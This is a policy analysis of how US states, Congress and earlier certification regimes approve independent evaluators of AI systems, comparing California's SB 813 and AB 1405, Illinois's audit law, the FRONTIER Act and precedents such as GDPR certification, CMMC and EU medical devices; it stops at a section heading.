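Legislators replaced the licensing scheme with a feasibility study before the bill passed. According to PRIA's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026), the governor approved the bill on 8 April after votes of 84 to 14 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required a joint commission of legislators to consider, among other matters, whether measurable metrics of risk exist, what methods evaluators use, and what other states do. The commission would look into licensing only if it first recommended a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

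Those are sensible questions, but doubts about test methods did not prompt them. Hayes told Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) that he turned the bill into a study because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened the broadband funds of states that regulated AI. Virginia stood to lose $1.48 billion. By October, after a federal agency had reported approving all the broadband projects, Hayes was promising AI regulation in the 2027 session (Radio IQ's *Delegate*, 2026). Virginia is therefore poor evidence that legislators who look closely at AI evaluators decide to wait.

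According to the same report, a researcher for Virginia's legislative audit commission told lawmakers that the office that drafts their bills has limited expertise in technology law, and that hiring outside counsel might be cheaper than building that expertise. A state without enough expertise to draft the law will probably also struggle to judge applicants' benchmarks.

### The case for setting requirements early

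#### Evaluators need time to prepare

British firms told their government that they struggle to recruit people who can evaluate AI, and that they train auditors in-house because useful outside courses are scarce or expensive. Firms are unlikely to invest much in training until they know what an approving body will look for.

Approval also takes time. UKAS's pilot for AI management systems took about 16 months to produce a first accreditation, although international standards already existed for most of the work. If California's first designations took as long after 1 May 2027, they would come in September 2028, and legislators would see the first annual reports in late 2029 at the earliest. California could move faster, since its agency may rely mainly on documents. But a legislature that waited for settled test methods before starting this process would add the approval time to the wait.

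Publishing criteria would provide most of this benefit. A state can tell firms what it will require without approving anybody, so the need for lead time does not by itself justify early designations.

#### Bad habits form early

AI developers and evaluators are forming contracts and business relationships now. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, CalMatters reported. If developers get used to choosing their evaluators and controlling what those evaluators publish, they will resist losing that control later, and evaluators that accept such terms will have taken business from those that refused.

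Nobody has measured how quickly these habits become hard to change in AI, so this argument is plausible but untested. It works well for rules of conduct, such as a ban on paying evaluators according to their results, because new research on testing is unlikely to overturn them. But it doesn't extend to test methods, because a state might lock in an early method that turns out to be wrong.

#### Buyers need a signal

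Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, promotes the IVO model as a way for companies to earn a "trusted seal of approval". Buyers do have trouble telling evaluators apart. The British government surveyed certifications of competence in AI assurance and found that their quality was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

How much a seal helps buyers depends on what the approving body checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 evaluators use sound tests. A state that checks only conduct designates 57 of those 60, along with 28 of the 40 with poor tests, since a well-run firm can have a bad method. Of the 85 designated evaluators, 67% use sound tests, compared with 60% of all evaluators. If the state could also check methods well enough to designate only 54 of the evaluators with sound tests and 8 of those with poor ones, the figure would be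 87%. A buyer gains a little from the conduct check, but loses if the seal leads them to stop asking about methods. The gain is small whenever conduct and method quality are only loosely related.

### The case against, and what would answer it

#### Empty badges

The Business Software Alliance warned that California could give a government designation to organisations whose expertise, methods and records vary widely, and the text of SB 813 supports that concern. The agency could address part of it by recognising accreditation as proof of competence, since the law directs the agency to align with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable.

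For methods, the honest course is to limit what the accreditation covers. Virginia's original bill would have required each licence to state the risks and market segments it covered. California's agency could set similar limits, because applicants must already list their benchmarks and methods. A designation might then read "for testing whether models help with cyberattacks, by the methods in annex A", with a sentence explaining that the state has not validated those methods. SB 813 requires a notice about AI systems but no similar notice about evaluators.

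#### Lock-in

The Alliance also feared that early designation would favour particular methods, and the British government worried that certified processes would be slow to change. SB 813 carries less of this risk than the June draft because the state will not write a method that everyone must follow. Lock-in could still happen less visibly, because the agency will learn from its first applicants and may come to treat their benchmarks as normal and a newcomer's better one as odd.

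An expiry date forces a regulator to reconsider whether an evaluator should keep its designation. Under the 2025 drafts of SB 813, a designation would have lasted three years before needing renewal, but the final law sets no fixed term. Virginia's original bill included a useful complement, a duty to revoke a licence once new technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete. A scheduled review forces the same reconsideration of the criteria. The June draft required one at least yearly, but a July amendment changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be reviewing constantly. That is a reasonable concern for a body with dozens of standards, but the agency will have only one set of criteria, so a fixed annual review would take little work.

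#### Fragmentation

TechNet expected each state to develop its own version of IVOs. That worry is reasonable, but it applies more to test methods than to conduct rules. An evaluator that follows the strictest state's conflict-of-interest rule will usually satisfy the other states' rules too. But if two states require different harmful-request tests, the evaluator has to run both, and a chatbot could pass one and fail the other. Slight mistakes by several states would therefore cause fewer problems in criteria for evaluators than in standards for AI systems.

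An agreement to accept approvals granted elsewhere would help with this objection, but expiry dates and provisional status would not. SB 813 contains a weak form of such an agreement, requiring the agency, where practicable, to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Waiting would prevent fragmentation only if every other state also waited. The November recommendations would increase fragmentation if California wrote its own baseline standards, although they do refer to national and international ones.

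#### False confidence

Designating an evaluator may lead people to trust its verdicts more than the evidence justifies, and this risk grows with the consequences attached to those verdicts. Under the drafts that gave certified developers immunity or a presumption of care, misplaced trust would have led plaintiffs to lose lawsuits. Under the final text, a court can hear that an audit took place and then ask what it covered.

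Provisional status answers this objection most directly, because it lets buyers and courts know that the approving body is still learning. Connecticut's legislature took this approach in May 2026, when it passed what Fathom (2026) described as a pilot programme for voluntary verification. But the pilot also gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in litigation, and a trial badge that works like a full one in court is not really provisional. A pilot should not confer legal benefits until its results are in.

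| Safeguard | Objection it meets | Text that included it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the designation names the risks, systems and methods | Empty badges; false confidence | Virginia's bill as introduced | Buyers see the badge and never read the scope |
| Provisional status: the approval is a trial, with no legal benefits yet | False confidence | Connecticut's pilot, in part; the June draft of SB 813 allowed pilots of standards | Officials extend the trial without looking at its results |
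| Expiry date: the evaluator must qualify again | Lock-in; empty badges | SB 813's 2025 drafts, with three-year terms | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Scheduled review of the criteria | Lock-in | SB 813's June 2026 draft, yearly | Reviewers have no new evidence to work with |

Reviewing a designation when it expires requires evidence of how well the evaluator performs. A provisional designation could, for example, lapse after 18 months unless the evaluator had taken part in a proficiency test, whatever its score. This would produce the comparisons between laboratories that the field lacks. SB 813 neither requires nor expressly forbids such a condition. It is unclear whether the agency could impose one through its application requirements. Legislators who expect to revisit the law this winter could settle the point in a sentence.

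They will also have to decide what happens to IVOs designated under the voluntary scheme if the state later requires frontier developers to use IVOs. If the designations carried over automatically, evaluators that had qualified on the basis of staff, conflicts of interest and paperwork would gain the authority to judge whether a developer can shut down a dangerous model. The early designations would do no harm under the mandatory scheme if evaluators had to apply again, with a scope written for that job and methods checked by someone outside the evaluator.

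## How earlier approval schemes fared when they opened in stages

California follows several governments that created a framework for approving evaluators before anyone could issue a valid assessment. The EU did this for data protection, cybersecurity and medical devices, and the United States did it for defence contractors and voting machines. New York City required audits of hiring software without approving auditors. Their records test the arguments about lead time, empty badges and lock-in.

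The table counts complete months from each framework's adoption to the first certificate issued under it. For data protection and defence contractors, it uses the earliest date a certificate was possible, so the true intervals are longer.

| Scheme | Framework adopted | Criteria final | First evaluator approved | First certificate | Months, framework to certificate | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
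| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 27 April 2016 | 13 May 2022 | 12 October 2022 | After 12 October 2022 | More than 77 | Missing criteria |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, first scheme | 17 April 2019 | 31 January 2024 | Early 2025 | By 2 April 2025 | 71 | Missing scheme rules |
| EU medical device regulation | 5 April 2017 | In the regulation | January 2019 | During 2019 | 21 to 32 | Slow approval and too few evaluators |
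| US defence contractors (CMMC) | 31 January 2020 | 15 October 2024 | June 2021 | After 16 December 2024 | More than 58 | Missing final rule, then few contractors ready |
| US voting machines, first guidelines | 29 October 2002 | December 2005 | February 2007 | February 2009 | 75 | Missing criteria and slow approval |
| US voting machines, guidelines 2.0 | 10 February 2021 | 10 February 2021 | By the end of 2022 | 7 July 2025 | 52 | Probably weak demand |
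| New York City hiring software | 11 December 2021 | 6 April 2023 | No approval required | No certificates, only published audits | – | No delay to the duty, but few employers published audits |

Five of the six intervals are longer than four years. All these schemes started with the framework, so the table can't show whether waiting would have been quicker. The table also covers only speed, and the fastest scheme, for medical devices, caused the most disruption because manufacturers could not do without its certificates.

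### Years spent writing the criteria

Article 42 of the GDPR lets a company obtain a certificate that a particular use of personal data complies with the regulation, and Article 43 sets conditions for the bodies that issue these certificates. Neither article contains the detailed criteria that a certifier would check. The regulation's duties applied from 25 May 2018, more than four years before any approved certifier existed. Because certification was voluntary, no company broke the law by lacking a certificate, and legislators did not have to postpone anything.

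Luxembourg was the first country to fill the gap. Its data protection authority, the CNPD, drafted criteria with local organisations, then submitted them to the other European authorities for examination (CNPD, *Luxembourg becomes the first country to introduce a certification mechanism*, 2022). The European Data Protection Board, on which those authorities sit, then gave a formal opinion. The CNPD adopted the criteria 72 months after the regulation, on 13 May 2022 according to Grant Thornton (2023), an accounting firm that later became a certifier under them.

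Approving certifiers took far less time. The CNPD accredited EY PFS Solutions five months later, the first such accreditation in Europe, according to CNPD's *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022). Grant Thornton followed in May 2023. The Luxembourg scheme uses ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, so it could draw on firms that already knew how to do the work. The first criteria for an EU-wide seal came even later than Luxembourg's, with the Board giving its favourable opinion on 10 October 2022, according to CNPD's *European Data Protection Seal* (2022).

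The EU Cybersecurity Act shows the same delay even more clearly, because its first scheme did not need a new test method. The Act created a procedure for EU-wide cybersecurity certificates. The first scheme, EUCC, covers products such as chips, smart cards and software, and is based on the Common Criteria. According to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, which sells such products, 17 member states already used this method. Turning it into an EU scheme still took 57 months.

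Laboratories and certifiers then moved quickly. Member states could issue EUCC certificates from 27 February 2025, and the French cybersecurity agency had issued two by 2 April, according to *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. (The scheme was adopted in January 2024, as Thales correctly states, and came into force on 27 February 2024, which ENISA gives as the adoption date.) Private certifiers have since issued certificates too. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes one that atsec issued for a file-erasing program.

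Older national arrangements gave buyers something to rely on throughout the delay of nearly six years, so the delay did little visible harm. Thales describes a transition period, ending in January 2026, during which EUCC replaced the agreement under which European countries had recognised one another's certificates.

In both cases the approving bodies could have saved the most time by finishing the criteria sooner. Approving evaluators earlier would have saved little time, because competent firms were ready within weeks or months once they knew what to check. This supports giving evaluators early notice of requirements, but not designating them early.

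### Too few notified bodies for medical devices

The EU medical device regulation included requirements for evaluators from the start. Notified bodies were already certifying devices under older EU laws, but they all had to qualify again under the regulation. BSI's British arm was the first to qualify, in January 2019, and the first certificates under the regulation followed that year.

Makers of all but the simplest medical devices need a certificate from a notified body to sell in the EU, so the number of notified bodies mattered more than the date the first was designated. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, counts 18 in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. When it took effect on 26 May 2021, the EU had at most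 25 notified bodies.

Devices with certificates under the older laws could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023 legislators extended this to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by that September. This condition was sensible because an unconditional extension would have let manufacturers put off applying until the new deadline was close.

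The queue is still long. Chen (2026), a medical technology consultant writing about the Commission's survey of notified bodies, reports 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates by October 2025, a difference of 15,626. Notified bodies are also no longer issuing more certificates each year. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, the total issued by members of the notified bodies' association rose from 5,727 to 11,292 in 2024 and to 16,453 in 2025, an increase of 5,565 in the first year and 5,161 in the second. At the 2025 rate, clearing the gap would take about three years, until late 2028, after the deadline for the riskier devices. This estimate is rough because some applications will fail, new ones will arrive, and not every notified body belongs to the association.

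Notified bodies are responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises an earlier round of the Commission's survey, from August 2025. In it, 60% of notified bodies said certificates covering both the product and the manufacturer's quality system took 13 to 18 months on average, and 29% said 19 to 24 months. On average, the file was with the manufacturer for 58% of the time. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete (39%), followed by the notified body not being approved to certify that type of device (26%).

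Counting approved bodies can also overstate capacity. Of the 41 in the association's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, six had issued between 300 and 1,000, and the other 33 had each issued fewer than 300. A regulator that announced it had approved 41 evaluators would give manufacturers little idea of how long they would wait.

If California makes its evaluators apply again when a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory, it must allow time for the second round. More than three years after the EU adopted its device regulation, only 18 notified bodies had completed their second round. Buyers can also end up with fewer products to choose from. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules.

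### Assessors approved before the rule was final

The closest precedent for approving evaluators early is the US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors already had to protect sensitive government information, but mostly reported on their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they protected the information inconsistently. Under CMMC, outside assessors would check their compliance.

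The department published the first version of the programme in January 2020 and agreed in March that a new private organisation, CMMC-AB, would accredit the assessors. In June 2021 CMMC-AB announced the first authorised assessor and said assessments could start that summer once the programme materials were final. Five months later the department announced a simplified version with fewer levels. The final rule that assessors would certify against came into force on 16 December 2024, 42 months after the first assessor was announced.

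Approving assessors early did not guarantee that they were checked carefully. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reported in January that the department had not ensured that the process for authorising assessors worked properly. The department had left the accreditation body to check that candidates met 12 requirements, under a contract that paid it nothing. By then the accreditation body had been running the process for more than four years.

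It is hard to judge whether the long preparation produced enough assessors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 92 authorised organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, for a defence industry of about 200,000 companies. Most of those companies would not need an outside assessment, but GAO criticised the department for having no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the assessments.

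Companies that sell CMMC services describe spare capacity. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* puts February 2026 output at 125 certificates, 8% of the capacity for 1,496. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* expects 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, which the department had not expected before the end of 2027. But PreVeil, another vendor, quotes Matt Travis, the head of the accreditation body, saying in June that the 105 authorised organisations were "all pretty busy". Both accounts could be true if, as ISI says, so few contractors were ready that assessors spent their time on advice and practice assessments. All three vendors gain when contractors hurry to prepare, so their figures warrant caution, although low output is consistent with the medical device evidence about incomplete applications.

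Neither GAO nor the vendors could observe what would happen once the certificate became compulsory for many contracts. The department had planned that step for 10 November 2026, a year after self-assessments began, but suspended it on 13 July. In the meantime the department, now called the Department of War, will rely on self-assessments and selected government checks, according to its *About CMMC*. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reported that officials also told contracting staff to remove the outside-assessment requirement from solicitations and existing contracts. A binding instruction confirmed the suspension in September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

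The department gave cost as its reason, especially for small firms. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the costs. The department estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor. The government's agency for small businesses put the total at about $594,000, partly because many companies did not yet meet security rules that had applied to them for years. Much of the cost that led to the pause was therefore the cost of meeting older rules, and the assessors would have exposed companies that had not met them. CSIS also notes that a 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten were breaking those rules, so the fallback to self-assessment has a poor record.

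Some demand for certification continued during the pause. In a summer survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, 78.2% of contractors were still pursuing certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger companies they supply had paused their own requirements. The sample may lean towards Redspin's contacts. Still, large customers can evidently create demand for certificates without a legal deadline, which is relevant to California's voluntary scheme.

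In October the department's review team outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The outside-assessment step was still on hold on 18 November, when the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for, pass and pay for an assessment (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). He and other witnesses asked the department to mark more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would need assessing.

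CMMC is also an example of lock-in. It checks contractors against the second revision of a NIST security standard. NIST published the third revision in May 2024, five months before the final CMMC rule, and the department has not adopted it. The accreditation body and its training arm told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after new regulations and guidance. Hundreds of assessors had trained on the second revision by then, which makes each change more expensive.

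### Voting machines and a shortage of buyers

A 2002 US law required a new federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), to accredit laboratories and certify voting machines. The agency's commissioners took office only in December 2003. They adopted the first guidelines for machines two years later, accredited the first laboratories in February 2007 and certified the first machine in February 2009. The guidelines came about halfway through the 75 months between the law and the first certification. EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) explains that states could choose whether to use the programme. Before the first certification, they continued to use machines that an association of state election officials had qualified under an earlier scheme.

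In the second wave, the guidelines changed while laboratories were already operating. The EAC adopted version 2.0 in February 2021, and laboratories had to gain accreditation for the new version before they could test against it. Hart InterCivic reports that its Verity Vanguard received the first certificate on 7 July 2025. SLI Compliance tested the system, and its *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report* (2025) lists accreditations from NIST's laboratory programme and the EAC.

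Laboratory approval explains at most 22 of those 52 months. Weak demand probably explains much of the rest, because machines certified to earlier versions remain certified and counties rarely replace them. The steps that remain between federal certification and sales include state testing, funding, procurement and staff training (EAC, 2025). Texas later became the sixth state to approve the machine, according to Hart InterCivic.

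Old versions of a standard stay in use for a long time when nothing forces a change. In May 2015, Hart InterCivic (2015) announced that its newly designed voting system had been certified under the 2005 guidelines, although the EAC had adopted an update weeks earlier. A buyer could truthfully describe that system as new and federally certified, even though the criteria it met were almost ten years old.

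### Audits without approved auditors in New York City

Local Law 144 is the only one of the six cases that concerns AI. It bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The council passed it in 2021, and the duty formally applied from 1 January 2023. The city adopted its rules that April and began enforcement on 5 July 2023, 18 months after the law was enacted. Auditors did not need approval, so no approval queue could delay the duty.

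The rules require the auditor to divide the tool's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio once it has published the figure. The rules exclude auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but do not require proof of competence.

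In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

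*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports interviews with people working under the law. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. An approving body could have set conduct requirements on both points without waiting for better test methods.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

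Approving auditors would not have fixed most of this. An employer that decides its tool is exempt does not hire an auditor, approved or not, and a complaint that goes to the wrong office does not lead to enforcement. New York is good evidence that an audit duty fails without clear coverage and enforcement, but weaker evidence about bad auditors, because too few audits became public to say much about their quality.

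### How far the cases apply to AI

The products in these schemes all change more slowly than chatbots. METR added tasks to its tests twice in 2026, while the fastest scheme in the table took at least 21 months to issue a certificate. If an AI scheme wrote today's test into its criteria and took as long, the test would probably be obsolete before the scheme issued its first certificate. Criteria that require a validated method without naming one would last longer, but the accreditor would have to judge each method, which takes AI expertise that the CNPD and the EAC did not need.

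Certificates that cover only one version of a product create a further problem, because each change needs review. When Hart InterCivic wanted to make clerical corrections to two documents describing its certified machine, a laboratory analysed the change and the EAC approved it by letter (EAC's *Hart InterCivic, Inc. Hart ECO-01743 Submitted for Approval* (2026)). Minor mechanical and cosmetic improvements went through the same steps (EAC's *Hart InterCivic, Inc. ECO-01695 Submitted for Approval* (2025)). This works for a voting machine because an engineer can read the description of a new hinge and conclude that it doesn't affect vote counting. But a small amount of extra training can change a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so someone has to run the tests again. If a certificate took 15 months and the developer replaced its model every six months, two newer versions would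 be out before the certificate arrived.

The EUCC laboratories could move quickly because they already shared an evaluation method. Among AI evaluations, management-system certification comes closest to having one, and the British pilot approved BSI within about two years of the publication of the standard that clients are certified against. Laboratories that test chatbots have no equivalent of the Common Criteria, so the long wait for criteria under the GDPR and the first voting guidelines is a better guide for them. Their wait could be longer still because the science is unsettled.

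Earlier shortages of evaluators are a weaker guide to frontier AI. Notified bodies for medical devices faced tens of thousands of applications, and CMMC assessors had to cover a large share of the defence industry, but only a small number of companies build the most capable models. A few good evaluators could cover them all, though finding people with the right expertise and access would be difficult. Rules for ordinary business uses of AI, such as recruitment software, could bring in thousands of companies at once. For those rules, the experience with medical devices is a more useful warning, including for the EU's AI Act, which relies on notified bodies for some systems. An authority planning such a scheme should count how many assessments its approved evaluators can finish in a year, and how many clients have their documents ready, before it sets the date when certificates become compulsory.

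## Choosing who approves evaluators, and with what legal force

In July 2026 Illinois ordered audits of AI companies without setting up a process for approving the auditors. New York City had done the same for hiring software. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California has since created a register of AI auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a federal licence. These arrangements differ mainly in who can turn away an unsuitable evaluator. In Illinois that is the developer, which hires the evaluator.

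### Audits by evaluators nobody approves

Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 7 July and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

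The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as confirming that the company is complying with its own standards. A company could therefore get a clean report by following a weak framework. But checking a company's conduct against a document is much closer to ordinary auditing than judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the lack of approval for auditors probably does less harm here than it would in a safety test.

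The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813. Financial auditors have standards of that name. The trade associations' 2025 letter against a California auditing bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The associations had a motive to say so, but nobody has since produced AI audit standards that everyone accepts. Each developer and its auditor will have to agree on what the Illinois phrase means, and the Attorney General can presumably object only after the audit.

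The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, explain the methods and how conflicts of interest were handled, and carry the lead auditor's signature. These disclosures help outsiders recognise a bad auditor after its first bad audit, which approval is supposed to prevent.

Other states have had trouble getting this far. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but it disappeared during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern centre. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic supported it while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had publicly supported the Illinois law, and may have treated the two differently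 because a yearly check against a company's own framework costs a developer far less than testing its models three times a year.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves developers to find their own evaluators. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the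 risk is acceptable.

That second exception deals sensibly with a shortage of evaluators, because a duty nobody can fulfil would either block every release or go unenforced. But the developer decides whether any candidate was good enough, and it has an interest in the answer. An official list of approved evaluators would make it easy to check a developer's claim that it found nobody suitable.

Voluntary promises leave even more to the developer. The six companies' pledge of September 2026 gives no outsider the power to reject the evaluator a company picks.

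### California's register

Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency will also designate evaluators under SB 813.

To register, an auditor must supply:

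- its business name and contact information;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST.

The auditor must list any accreditations it has but isn't required to have one. The summary doesn't mention a competence test either, so a newcomer with a well-written procedure and no experience could register.

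AB 1405 is much stricter about conduct after registration. Auditors may not take work where a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. A researcher who ran the client's safety testing until two months ago could not audit it, although someone who left the sales department last week might be able to. The general rule on employment interests could also cover an evaluator who is negotiating a job with the client, a case that the checklist question in AEF-1 missed. The 12-month limit is short compared with the 48 months that the journal PNAS uses for competing interests, but it is more practical for a small profession.

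Each report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, propose remedies for any deficiencies and include a signed statement of compliance. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They have 90 days to tell the agency about changes that affect their published entry.

Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement against them. This avoids a problem with requiring "accredited" evaluators, since accountants work outside the accreditation system. It also relies on a regulator that already knows how to discipline firms. But the Board's existing checks test accounting skill, and a good accountant may know little about AI.

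If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. A removed auditor can no longer do covered audits in California, so AB 1405 combines easy entry with a licence's power to exclude. This should work reasonably well against dishonest auditors, whose conduct leaves evidence, but less well against honest auditors who are incompetent. Auditors must also print their registration number on advertisements for covered audits, and some customers will take the number as a sign of quality.

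The governor's order appears to require the register to open by 1 December 2027, 13 months before registration becomes compulsory. (The Mondaq summary also gives 1 May 2027 in one place, but that is the order's date for the SB 813 criteria.) Laboratories that only measure what a model can do probably don't need to register, because they don't audit internal controls. But designation under SB 813 builds on registration, so a laboratory that wants to be an independent verification organisation may have to register for a kind of work it doesn't do.

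### A federal licence for the few largest developers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create the most demanding approval process for evaluators. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House referred it to two committees when it was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not become law. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers and give each tier the duties of those below it.

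| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required, but the developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own risk framework, by a third party that needs no licence |
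| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

The sponsors first planned to require licensed evaluators more widely. Their June discussion draft would have made every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue retain a licensed IVO, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI testing centre within NIST, would have issued the licences. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and limits the requirement to the top tier. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, described the targets as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan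 FRONTIER Act*. With so few clients, even strict licensing need not cause a shortage of evaluators.

The thresholds are flawed because the Under Secretary may raise them by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, as seems likely, some of those models will fall below 10²⁶ operations and outside the system, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

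#### What an applicant must prove

A licence applicant submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The plan also explains how the applicant would prescribe fixes and check them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must then make two findings.

One condition is that the applicant is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than AEF-1's condition, which covers control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. A strict reading could exclude some of the best candidates, because experienced evaluators have often worked for AI companies or used their free computing credits. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations how much contact with the industry is acceptable.

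The other finding is that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the assessed models reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year, which the benefits of a widely used model could plausibly outweigh. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. No chatbot or agent test has reached the predictive level of the maturity scale, so regulators can't yet use tests to determine which estimate is right.

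Virginia's original bill had the same problem. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, which could at least better inform the Under Secretary's judgement.

#### How an evaluator loses its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of six findings. Several concern conduct, such as a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it or a loss of independence. Two others are that new technology has made the evaluator's methods obsolete and that the models it verified did not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

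The last ground is fairer than Virginia's version, under which an evaluator could have lost its licence over a single harmful incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But it has no defence if it missed a weakness that no method of the time could have found. An evaluator would be safest reporting every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would bury the important findings among trivial ones. The regulations could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to rank their findings by seriousness.

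#### What the licence is worth

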